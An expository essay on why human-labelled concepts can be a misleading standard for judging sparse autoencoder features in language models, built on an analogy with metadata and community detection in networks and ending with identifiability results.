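# When human labels are the wrong standard for judging features found inside AI models

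## Features, dictionaries and scores based on labels

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it begins by breaking the numbers a model computes while processing an input into simpler parts, called features. Researchers then have to check whether they found the right features. They often do this by comparing the features with concepts that people have already labelled, such as the language of a text or the square a chess piece stands on, and giving the method a lower score if the two don't match.

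### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model whose activations had 512 numbers, each the output of one artificial neuron. Reading an activation neuron by neuron doesn't work well. For example, one neuron in their model responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

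The usual alternative is to look at directions. A list of 512 numbers is also an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, and a feature (a distinction the model represents internally) can correspond to any direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present in the input. This is a hypothesis with a fair amount of evidence behind it, and most of the methods below assume it.

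In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, which stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap like this, someone has to pull them apart again. Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the job. This is a small network that takes an activation $x$, turns it into a longer list $z$ in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the basic version, which in simplified notation is

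$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $c$ from the activation, multiplies by a matrix of weights $E$, adds a second offset $b$, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU). Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and is a candidate feature. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own column in the matrix $D$, which is a direction in activation space. If latent 7 is 3, latent 20 is 1 and all the others are zero, then the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is three times column 7, plus column 20, plus the offset $c$. A set of directions used to rebuild activations in this way is called a dictionary, or a decomposition.

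Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the values of the latents, which pushes the network to use few of them, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for using fewer latents. Gao and colleagues preferred a variant, TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

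The training loss uses no labels, so if a latent matches a human concept, the match has to come from the structure of the activations.

### Why there is no answer key

Ideally, one would grade a dictionary against a list of the features the model really has, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Developers train the model to predict text, and no one chooses or writes down the distinctions it learns as a by-product.

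The field has no agreed definition of a feature, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They take a feature to be a property of the input that most humans would recognise. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition but were unhappy with it. They argued that if AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, found a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold, that structure would be a feature even if people didn't understand it at first. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The choice affects how well human labels can serve as a standard, because the second definition might include many features that people are unable to write down, whereas the first includes only human concepts.

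Researchers can check an SAE against the true features when the data is artificial. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from 16,384 directions that they chose. In trained networks, the features are usually unknown and evaluations are mostly indirect, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers therefore use indirect measures to judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they combined reading examples by hand, counting how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models. Two years later Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight evaluations into one suite and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. They gave their reason when they announced the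 suite: "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that SAEBench has since become the de facto standard, but his audit found two of its scores too unreliable to use.

### Scores that depend on labels

A label is a property of the input that people have defined and annotated, and a supervised metric is any score that depends on how well a dictionary matches labels. The simplest ones treat a single latent as a detector for a single label. Say the label is "this token is French" and a sample contains 100 French tokens. The latent fires on 50 tokens, of which 40 are French. Its precision is the share of its firings that land on the label, 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Its recall is the share of labelled tokens that it catches, 40 out of 100, or 0.4. The F1 score combines the two:

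$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here it comes to about 0.53. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Looking at precision and recall separately helps show how a unit differs from its label. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high precision with low recall may mean that the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns. High recall with low precision may mean that it represents something broader, or that it responds to several unrelated things.

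Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in a small model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, which is good precision for such a rare property. In a handful of random examples, the latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. A recall score for the first latent alone would count those tokens as misses.

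Other metrics compare directions, so they need a labelled direction as a reference. This direction is known for artificial data, but for a real model it usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations (or from latents). The weights of a linear probe on activations are a direction in activation space. Two directions can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling both to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. One test in *SAEBench* trains a probe for each letter that a word can start with and treats the probe's direction as ground truth for how the model represents that letter. This is a fairly strong assumption. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but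 the model may not use that particular direction.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) extends the comparison to a whole dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the absolute cosine similarity between every latent's direction and every true direction, pair them off one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. Suppose there are two true directions, A and B, and two latents:

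| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Latent 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Latent 1 is the best match for both directions, but it can be paired with only one. Pairing it with B and latent 2 with A gives the highest total, so the MCC is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an MCC without this restriction. For each labelled concept, such as tense or sentiment, it uses the best-correlated latent, even if that latent is also the best match for another concept. It also correlates the latent's activity with the labels instead of comparing directions. If the numbers in the table were correlations of that kind, this method would give 0.85.

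k-sparse probing relaxes the demand for a single matching latent. For each label, the evaluator picks the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on fresh data. If the label is "this biography is of a nurse" and $k$ is 1, the score depends on how well one latent separates nurses from everyone else. SAEBench runs 35 such tasks, drawn from five datasets. Gao and colleagues had earlier tried every latent in turn on 61 tasks and kept the best one for each. They conceded that the method rests on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

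Board games offer a much fuller set of labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models whose only training data was lists of moves from chess or Othello games. For chess, they wrote a catalogue with one property for every type of piece on every square, 768 in all, plus strategic properties such as pins. To calculate coverage, they find the latent with the highest F1 for each property in a catalogue, such as "there is a knight on f3", and average those best scores. A dictionary scores 1 only if it has a perfect detector for every property in the catalogue. They acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the preconceptions of whoever writes the catalogue.

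The remaining supervised metrics rely on interventions, which are deliberate changes to an activation. RAVEL copies selected latent values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and scores whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as its language. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as accountants, and measures how much more this degrades the probe for accountants than the probes for attorneys or dentists. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, zeroes the latents tied to gender, and measures how much better the classifier then distinguishes the two professions.

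All of these scores cover only a small part of a dictionary. With $k = 1$, SAEBench's 35 probing tasks examine at most 35 latents, in SAEs that have up to about 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues list as a limitation that their suite can only test concepts for which someone has reliable labels.

### Scores that need no fixed list of labels

The obvious way to avoid labels is to score an SAE on its own training objective. Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between an activation and its rebuilt version. Sparsity is usually the average number of latents active at once, written $L_0$. Both take little compute and neither involves human concepts, but together they don't show whether a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE that has unlimited latents but may use only one at a time. It could give every possible activation its own latent and rebuild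 everything perfectly with an $L_0$ of 1, but we would learn nothing about the model's structure.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of the latents so that each subset can rebuild the activation without the rest. In SAEBench, they reconstructed activations somewhat worse than their rivals but scored clearly better on several supervised metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same pattern on artificial data, where they could check against the true features instead of relying on labels. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best despite rebuilding the activations poorly. So reconstruction can't simply replace labels as the standard for judging features.

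In automated description, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model gets the description and a mixed set of new passages, and predicts which will activate the latent. Its accuracy is the latent's score. Nobody has to decide in advance which concepts the latents should match, which is an advantage over every metric in the previous group. But the scores can still be too high. Gao and colleagues recount a case in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well.

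The procedure also requires that someone can put the latent's meaning briefly into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to this requirement. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, whether or not the person can say why. In their test, the reader sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the intruder. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test doesn't require an explanation in words, but the reader still has to sense a pattern, so a latent that tracked something like the AlphaFold example could fail here too.

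*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an SAE's features align with concepts that humans understand. By that definition, a dictionary that matches good labels poorly is poorly interpretable. This alignment is reasonable to measure, especially for someone who wants to use the features, but it is different from whether the dictionary describes the model correctly. The two are easy to confuse because the same F1 score can be used to measure both.

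Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in removing spurious correlations in the language model Gemma-2-2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. They attribute the difference to the models, because the metric depends on a model representing professions and demographics robustly, and Pythia-160M probably doesn't.

Suppose a dictionary scores badly against labels, and no latent in it tracks "this text is French" well. The SAE may have missed a distinction that the model makes. Or the model may have no single feature for French, only separate ones for French nouns, French verbs and so on, and the SAE may have found all of them. The best F1 score is low in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the decomposition or the labels are wrong.

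## Why node labels are not the true communities of a network

Network scientists ran into this ambiguity years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. They also search for hidden structure without using labels, and they made a habit of grading their methods against whatever labels they had. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argued that this habit was a mistake and worked out what we can and can't conclude when the labels match poorly with the communities a method finds.

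### Planted communities and recorded labels

A network is a set of nodes with links between some of them. In a social network, the nodes are people and a link might mean that two people are friends. Community detection divides the nodes into groups, or communities, using only the pattern of links. In the simplest case, the members of a community have many links to each other and few to anyone else. Communities can also follow other patterns, such as a core that links to everyone and a periphery that links mostly to the core.

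A method for finding communities is easy to test on an artificial network. A researcher assigns the nodes to groups and then adds links at random, for example with a 30% chance of a link between two nodes in the same group and a 2% chance otherwise. These groups are planted communities, and a good method should find them. Testing an SAE on artificial activations uses the same idea.

For a real network, nobody knows the process that produced the links, so there are no planted communities to compare a method's results with. Researchers instead used metadata (recorded attributes of the nodes, such as a person's office or a gene's function). They called this metadata the "ground truth" and rated a method highly if its communities matched it.

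Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, tested how closely the groups that algorithms find match the node labels. They ran 11 algorithms on one artificial network, four small networks long used in the field, and a collection of larger ones with up to five million nodes (not every algorithm could finish on the largest). They measured agreement with normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if two divisions of the nodes are identical and 0 if a node's group in one division carries no information about its group in the other. Agreement was best on the artificial network and fairly good on the four small ones. On the large networks, except Amazon's network of products that people buy together, NMI rarely rose above 0.3 and was sometimes below 0.1. Their method also favoured high agreement, because they kept the best score from all the levels and settings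 of each algorithm and left out nodes that only one of the two divisions covered.

The results were no better when groups were compared one at a time. The researchers matched each metadata group to the detected community with which it had the highest Jaccard score, which is the number of nodes the two share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two sets of 10 nodes that share 5 would score 5/15, or 0.33. On the artificial network, four of the algorithms averaged 1.00. On Orkut, a social network where the metadata groups were ones users had joined, the two algorithms that finished averaged 0.01 and 0.00.

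Poor searching does not explain why one algorithm failed to recover the labels in a large network studied by Hric and colleagues, a map of the internet with countries as metadata. The algorithm tries to maximise modularity, a score that is high if more links fall inside groups than one would expect by chance. The division into countries had a modularity of 0.38, while the algorithm's best division had 0.52, so a better search for high modularity would not have led to the countries.

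Hric and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either the field's idea of a community was wrong, or links alone don't contain enough information to recover metadata groups.

### Four causes of a poor match

Peel and colleagues give a longer list. If the detected communities don't match the metadata, then one of the following may be true:

1. These particular metadata are irrelevant to the structure of the network.
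2. The communities and the metadata capture different aspects of the structure.
3. The network has no communities, or its links are so sparse that no method could detect them.
4. The algorithm performed poorly.

Errors in the data can produce the same effects. In a popular dataset of American college football games, the links came from one season and the teams' conference labels from another. A method could find the season's real structure and still be marked wrong on teams that had changed conference.

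According to Peel and colleagues, most researchers assumed that the algorithm was at fault, and a few considered that there might be no communities to find. Hardly anyone considered the first two causes. This may have biased the published literature, because a method that found real but unlabelled structure would have looked like a failure.

A good match is easier to interpret than a bad one. If the communities match people's offices far better than expected by chance, then offices are probably related to who links to whom. A bad match could have any of the four causes, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Peel and colleagues therefore designed two statistical tests, one for irrelevant metadata and one for metadata that capture a different aspect of the structure, and applied them to data from a law firm and malaria genes.

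### The stochastic block model

Their main example needs a precise definition of a community, which they take from the stochastic block model (SBM). In this model, the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on which groups the nodes belong to:

$$p_{ij} = \omega_{\pi_i \pi_j}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the group of node $i$, and $\omega_{rs}$ is the chance of a link between a node in group $r$ and a node in group $s$. The formula doesn't require links to be more common inside groups than between them, so the model also covers cores and peripheries, or groups whose nodes link mostly to nodes in other groups.

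To fit the model to a real network, one picks a division of the nodes into groups and uses the observed links to estimate the chance of a link for each pair of groups. If group 1 has 10 nodes, group 2 has 20, and there are 30 links between them, the estimate for that pair is 30/(10 × 20), or 0.15. From these estimates, one can calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly the observed network, which is called the likelihood of the division. The fitting algorithm searches for the division with the highest likelihood.

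The plain SBM assumes that all nodes in a group have the same expected degree, or number of links. Real networks often have a few hubs with a great many links. If a community contains both hubs and ordinary members, the plain model can often fit the network better by putting them in separate groups.

*Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2010) fixed this by giving each node its own parameter $\theta_i$ for how many links it tends to have. The expected number of links between two nodes becomes $\theta_i \theta_j \omega_{\pi_i \pi_j}$. In this degree-corrected SBM, the $\theta$ values account for the hubs, so the groups can describe whatever structure is left.

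### The karate club

In the 1970s, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded the social ties among the 34 members of a university karate club. The members split into two factions over the price of lessons, one around the instructor and one around the club's president. The network became a standard test for community detection, with the two factions treated as the correct communities.

Karrer and Newman fitted a plain and a degree-corrected stochastic blockmodel to Zachary's karate club network, each with two groups. The degree-corrected model recovered the club's factions except for one member on the boundary. The plain model put the well-connected members in one group and everyone else in the other. They wrote that the plain model "fails to split the network into the known factions", and they described the factions as the true communities.

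Peel and colleagues looked at the likelihood of many two-way splits instead of only the best one. Under the plain SBM, the likelihood has one peak at the faction split and a higher one at a split between leaders, who have many ties, and followers, who have few. Under the degree-corrected SBM, there are peaks at the same two splits, but the one at the faction split is higher. So both models find both patterns but rank them differently. A club can have two rival camps and also a few people whom everybody knows.

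Zachary could have recorded who the club's four officers were instead of recording its factions. Peel and colleagues point out that this label would probably follow the number of ties each member had. Anyone grading the two models against it might then conclude that the plain SBM was better and the degree-corrected one had failed. The conclusion would have reversed even though the network and the way the friendships formed were the same.

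Others have objected to the word "failed". *Dynamic degree-corrected blockmodels for social networks* (2017) mentions an earlier finding that the plain model recovers the factions if it has four groups, which are then merged in pairs. *Community detection for interaction networks* (2015) calls the verdict unfair, partly because the degree-corrected model needs an extra parameter for each of the 34 members.

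Karrer and Newman also argue for their model on grounds that don't depend on the factions. Well-connected people tend to have ties with each other simply because they have more ties, so a division into hubs and non-hubs tells us little beyond the degrees themselves. They want a method to report such a division only if it is still surprising once the degrees are known. This is reasonable, but it is a preference about what kind of structure to look for. In their tests on artificial networks, the degree-corrected model found planted communities that the plain model missed even when the search started from the correct answer. But they generated those networks from the degree-corrected model, so the result shows that the correction helps if a network was formed that way.

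One can also compare the two models without labels. *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models* (Yan, Shalizi and colleagues, 2012) tests whether the degree-corrected model improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. For the karate club, the evidence against the plain model was not clear-cut.

Even the faction labels do not match every member's friendships. Most algorithms put one member, whom Zachary called person number 9, in the president's group, but his label puts him in the instructor's. He had more ties to the president's side and had supported the president in the dispute. But he was two weeks away from his black belt exam, and joining the president's new club would have meant starting again as a novice, so he went with the instructor. An algorithm that assigns him to the president's group is marked wrong, even though it describes his friendships correctly.

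### The political blogs

Karrer and Newman's other example is a network of 1,222 American political blogs and the links between them on one day in 2005. The people who collected the data had labelled each blog liberal or conservative. The degree-corrected model's two groups had an NMI of 0.72 with these labels. The plain model again separated hubs from the rest, and its groups had an NMI of 0.0001. Karrer and Newman checked whether the search had failed. They found that the plain model's division had a higher likelihood than the political one, and that the algorithm arrived at it even when it started from the political labels.

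The political labels aren't the only evidence against the plain model, since Yan and colleagues decisively rejected it with their label-free test. But the labels also hid smaller groups within the liberal and conservative camps. Peel and colleagues note that dividing the camps further describes the network better, and that researchers overlooked these subgroups partly because the two-camp story was so appealing. *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) reports that a multilevel version of the SBM found 20 groups beneath the two main factions.

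A more detailed answer of this kind would lose marks. Imagine two camps of equal size, each divided into 10 equal groups, with no group crossing the political line. The NMI that Karrer and Newman use is twice the information that the two divisions share, divided by the sum of the information in each:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{2 \ln 2}{\ln 20 + \ln 2} \approx 0.38$$

This division contains all the information in the political labels and more, yet it would score about half as high as the two-group division that put some blogs in the wrong camp.

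### Two different distances

Peel and colleagues also state the problem formally. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the true communities and $g$ the process that turns them into a network, so that $\mathcal{G} = g(\mathcal{T})$. A detection method $f$ looks at the network and returns communities $\mathcal{C} = f(\mathcal{G})$. If $d$ is a distance between two divisions of the nodes, which is zero if they are the same, then the aim is to find

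$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; d(\mathcal{T}, f(\mathcal{G}))$$

Nobody can calculate this for a real network, because $\mathcal{T}$ is unknown. Researchers who use the metadata $\mathcal{M}$ as ground truth are solving a different problem:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \; d(\mathcal{M}, f(\mathcal{G}))$$

The solutions are guaranteed to agree only if the metadata $\mathcal{M}$ and the true communities $\mathcal{T}$ are the same. Suppose we measure distance by the number of nodes that would have to change groups, and the metadata differ from the true communities by 10 nodes. Method A finds the true communities exactly, and method B reproduces the metadata exactly.

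| | Distance to the true communities | Distance to the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 10 |
| Method B | 10 | 0 |

Anyone who can see only the right-hand column will choose method B. The score in that column depends on both how well the method works and how close the metadata are to the truth, and computing it more carefully can't separate the two. It would be a decent substitute for a score against the truth if we had independent reasons to think the metadata were very close to the truth, but we usually don't.

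### One network, several possible origins

The argument so far assumes that a network has one set of true communities, even if we can't see them. Peel and colleagues' first theorem is that, for any network, more than one $\mathcal{T}$ could have produced it, so the network alone isn't enough to identify the true communities.

The proof starts with any network of $N$ nodes. One way to produce it is to put all the nodes in a single group and link each pair with some probability $p$ between 0 and 1. This process can produce any network on those nodes. For example, with three nodes and $p = 0.5$, the chance of getting only a link between the first two is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Another way is to put each node in its own group and specify exactly how many links there are between each pair of groups, which produces the network with certainty. The same network can therefore come from a true division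 into one group or into $N$ groups.

Peel and colleagues admit that these two divisions aren't very interesting. The karate club network is a better example, since it could have come from a plain stochastic block model (SBM) whose groups are leaders and followers, or from a degree-corrected SBM whose groups are two factions. To recover "the" communities, one has to assume something about how the links formed.

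They also say that any division may plausibly have produced a given network, but their theorem shows only that more than one origin is possible, not that all of them are equally likely. A process that has to list every link in advance is also a poor explanation of the network.

### No free lunch

Their other theorem concerns whether one method can work best on every network. Here, a community detection problem is any network paired with any division of its nodes as the correct answer. Every method has the same accuracy when averaged uniformly over all such problems. This is a No Free Lunch theorem, and it builds on a 1996 result by David Wolpert about machine learning.

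The theorem depends on how one measures accuracy, and NMI favours some answers regardless of the network. For example, three nodes can be divided in five ways: all together, all separate, or one of three ways to leave a single node out. Suppose each of the five is equally likely to be correct. A method that always answers "all separate" then has an average NMI of 0.66, while one that always answers "all together" has an average of only 0.20.

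Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The average AMI is then 0 for each of the three answers that leave one node out. It is still 0.20 for "all together" and "all separate", but this advantage shrinks quickly as networks grow. With 10 nodes, it is one divided by 115,975, the number of possible divisions. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (McCarthy, Chen and Ebner, 2019) calls this advantage "a free morsel" and removes it by changing how AMI calculates chance agreement, which makes the theorem exact.

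The theorem holds for a fair measure because, for any one network, a uniform average counts each possible division as the correct answer once. Whatever division a method returns is therefore compared with every possible division once, and a fair measure gives every answer the same total over those comparisons. This is true of each network, so it is true of the whole collection.

Community detection is still worthwhile despite the two theorems, as Peel and colleagues say. One method may well beat the others on a restricted set of problems, such as gene networks. Metadata is also still useful, because a match between metadata and communities can show how the nodes' attributes relate to their links. And a low score can still count against a method, since poor performance is one of the four possible causes. The karate club and the two distances are enough to show that a score against metadata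 can mislead, so the argument about metadata doesn't need the No Free Lunch theorem. It would hold even if one method were the best on every network.

### Cheap lunches

*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* takes the theorem to mean that any method that succeeds on some networks must fail on others. Peel and colleagues also write that a bias which helps on one class of networks must hurt on others.

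Peixoto (2021), in *No free lunch in community detection?*, replies that the theorem averages over problems that are almost all meaningless. If every pairing of a network with a division is equally likely, the division has no connection to the links. His typical example is a completely random network of 100 nodes, randomly divided into 72 groups. No method could work out those groups from the links, and the best strategy is to ignore the network and guess, so "all algorithms perform equally poorly" on such problems. Problems in which the links do reflect the groups are a vanishingly small share of the total, so the theorem implies almost nothing about them.

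He uses compression to distinguish the two kinds of problem. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs of nodes, so recording whether each pair is linked takes 4,950 bits. If knowing the groups lets us record the network in fewer bits, the groups explain something about the network. For a typical problem among those the theorem averages over, knowing the groups can't reduce the number of bits.

The trade-off between methods can also be very small. Peixoto shows that combining $M$ equally weighted models into one general model adds at most $\log_2 M$ bits. Combining 1,000 models would add about 10 bits, while a network needs thousands. Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, call such small trade-offs "cheap lunches". They compared maximising modularity with a flexible SBM that arranges its groups in levels.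 The flexible model found exactly the same communities on artificial networks that suited modularity perfectly, but on networks that suited the flexible model, modularity's accuracy fell towards zero as the networks grew.

They then tried 509 real networks. For each method they calculated the description length, which is the number of bits needed to record both the groups and the network given those groups, so extra groups take extra bits to record. The best SBM variant did at least as well as the closest competing method, a degree-corrected form of modularity, on 96% of the networks. Modularity and Infomap, another popular method, often needed more bits than a model with no communities at all, which suggests that many of the groups they found were noise. In the few cases where one of them gave a shorter description than every SBM, the communities were usually similar. For college football,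 Infomap's description was clearly shorter, but its groups had an AMI of 0.94 with those of the best SBM.

This is good evidence that some methods are better than others on the networks people actually study, but it is limited to one family of models. Peixoto and Kirkley show that modularity and Infomap are close to restricted versions of the SBM, so their comparison was mostly between a general model and special cases of it. All of these methods could still do poorly on a network whose main structure was of some other kind.

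Peixoto and Kirkley's results don't support grading methods by metadata. They regard the true labels of a real network as unknowable, and they chose description length because it doesn't require any. They disagree with Peel and colleagues about whether one method can be better than another in general, but neither side would settle that question by checking which method recovers the karate club's factions.

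## Does the argument carry over to features inside models?

The argument that Peel and colleagues made about networks has a close counterpart for features:

1. A supervised metric measures how well a dictionary agrees with labels.
2. The aim is to find the structure that the model uses.
3. The labels can differ from that structure.
4. So a low score alone doesn't tell us its cause.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but the premise about the aim is the most disputed. Many people want something else from features, and the premise also depends on a model having one structure to find.

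### What the metrics measure

F1, coverage and k-sparse probing compare latents only with labels, so the premise about metrics is true of them almost by definition. It is less clearly true of metrics based on interventions, because they also depend on how the model behaves.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAEs on indirect object identification. The language model GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". Each sentence has three labels: the name that should come next, the name that occurs twice, and the order of the names. In one test, the researchers swap a few latents to try to change a label, for instance to make the model answer "Lucy" instead of "Anna". They run a separate search for each sentence to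 choose the latents, so an SAE can pass even if none of its latents matches a label.

But the labels still determine which changes the test requires. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations "risk overlooking useful feature dictionaries" that don't fit the concepts people chose. So the premise also applies to this kind of metric, though less strictly.

### What people want from features

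Researchers who want to know how a model works need to identify the structure it uses. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a theory for explaining how models work, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the model's internal workings.

Human labels are the right standard when the goal is to detect threats in messages. A latent that misses 60% of the threats is a poor detector, even if it corresponds exactly to a distinction the model makes. Makelov and colleagues defend their own labels in a similar way, arguing that the concepts people find salient are also the ones people want to control.

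Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this difference to explain why SAEs have done well in some studies and badly in others. They separate acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Detecting a concept and steering, which means changing activations to make a concept show up in the output, are both ways of acting on known concepts, because the researcher names the concept in advance. SAEs have often lost to simple alternatives at both. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model steered it better than an SAE did.

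In discovery, the researcher starts with a question and the concept is the answer. Movva and colleagues used an SAE to look for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline gets. Their method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did. An unreliable latent does less harm here, because researchers can annotate the headlines themselves for the concept it suggests and check whether that concept predicts engagement. The concept can be an ordinary one. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, and they give surprise as an example.

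They accept that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem, and mention increasingly positive results for SAEs on that problem too. So their distinction explains much of the disagreement about SAEs, but it doesn't settle which purpose matters more.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced basic feature extraction and steering with open SAEs for Llama 3.1, but the effects of steering depended heavily on its strength, the layer and the context. They conclude that research should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on predicting and controlling the model's output. If they are right, neither human labels nor the model's hidden structure is the final standard for judging features.

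### Whether there is one structure to find

Peel and colleagues showed that the same network can have several possible origins. Similar results exist for machine learning models, though few are about SAE features.

Disentanglement is the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape, size and position, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the factors are independent, they can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that would produce the same images equally often.

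For example, suppose the images show rectangles. Their width $w$ and height $h$, measured as deviations from the average, are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Now define

$$s = \frac{w + h}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t = \frac{w - h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The same images can be described by width and height or by size and elongation. In each pair, the two quantities are independent, and both pairs follow the same distribution. A method that sees only the images can't tell which pair produced them, and anyone with labels for width and height will mark size and elongation wrong.

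Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The data sets record the factors that generated each image, so the labels used for scoring were the true factors. The method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and regularisation strength (how heavily training penalises factors that are not separate) together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Label-free measures such as reconstruction error didn't reliably identify the good runs. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics can differ on what counts as disentangled.

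SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at once, which can make the answer unique again. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for this, based on the spark of a dictionary. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2m$, an activation has at most one decomposition into $m$ or fewer directions.

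Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. A decomposition that uses one direction is unique, because 3 is greater than 2. If two directions are allowed, uniqueness fails:

$$(2, 1) = 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 0) + (1, 1)$$

This condition applies to a fixed dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features themselves are identifiable, even when there are more features than dimensions, if each data point contains only a few of them and some other conditions hold. So a model's features may well be unique. But *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of the theory assumes a particular process generates the data. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is also poorly understood whether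 the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for a unique decomposition.

Even complete knowledge of a model needn't lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

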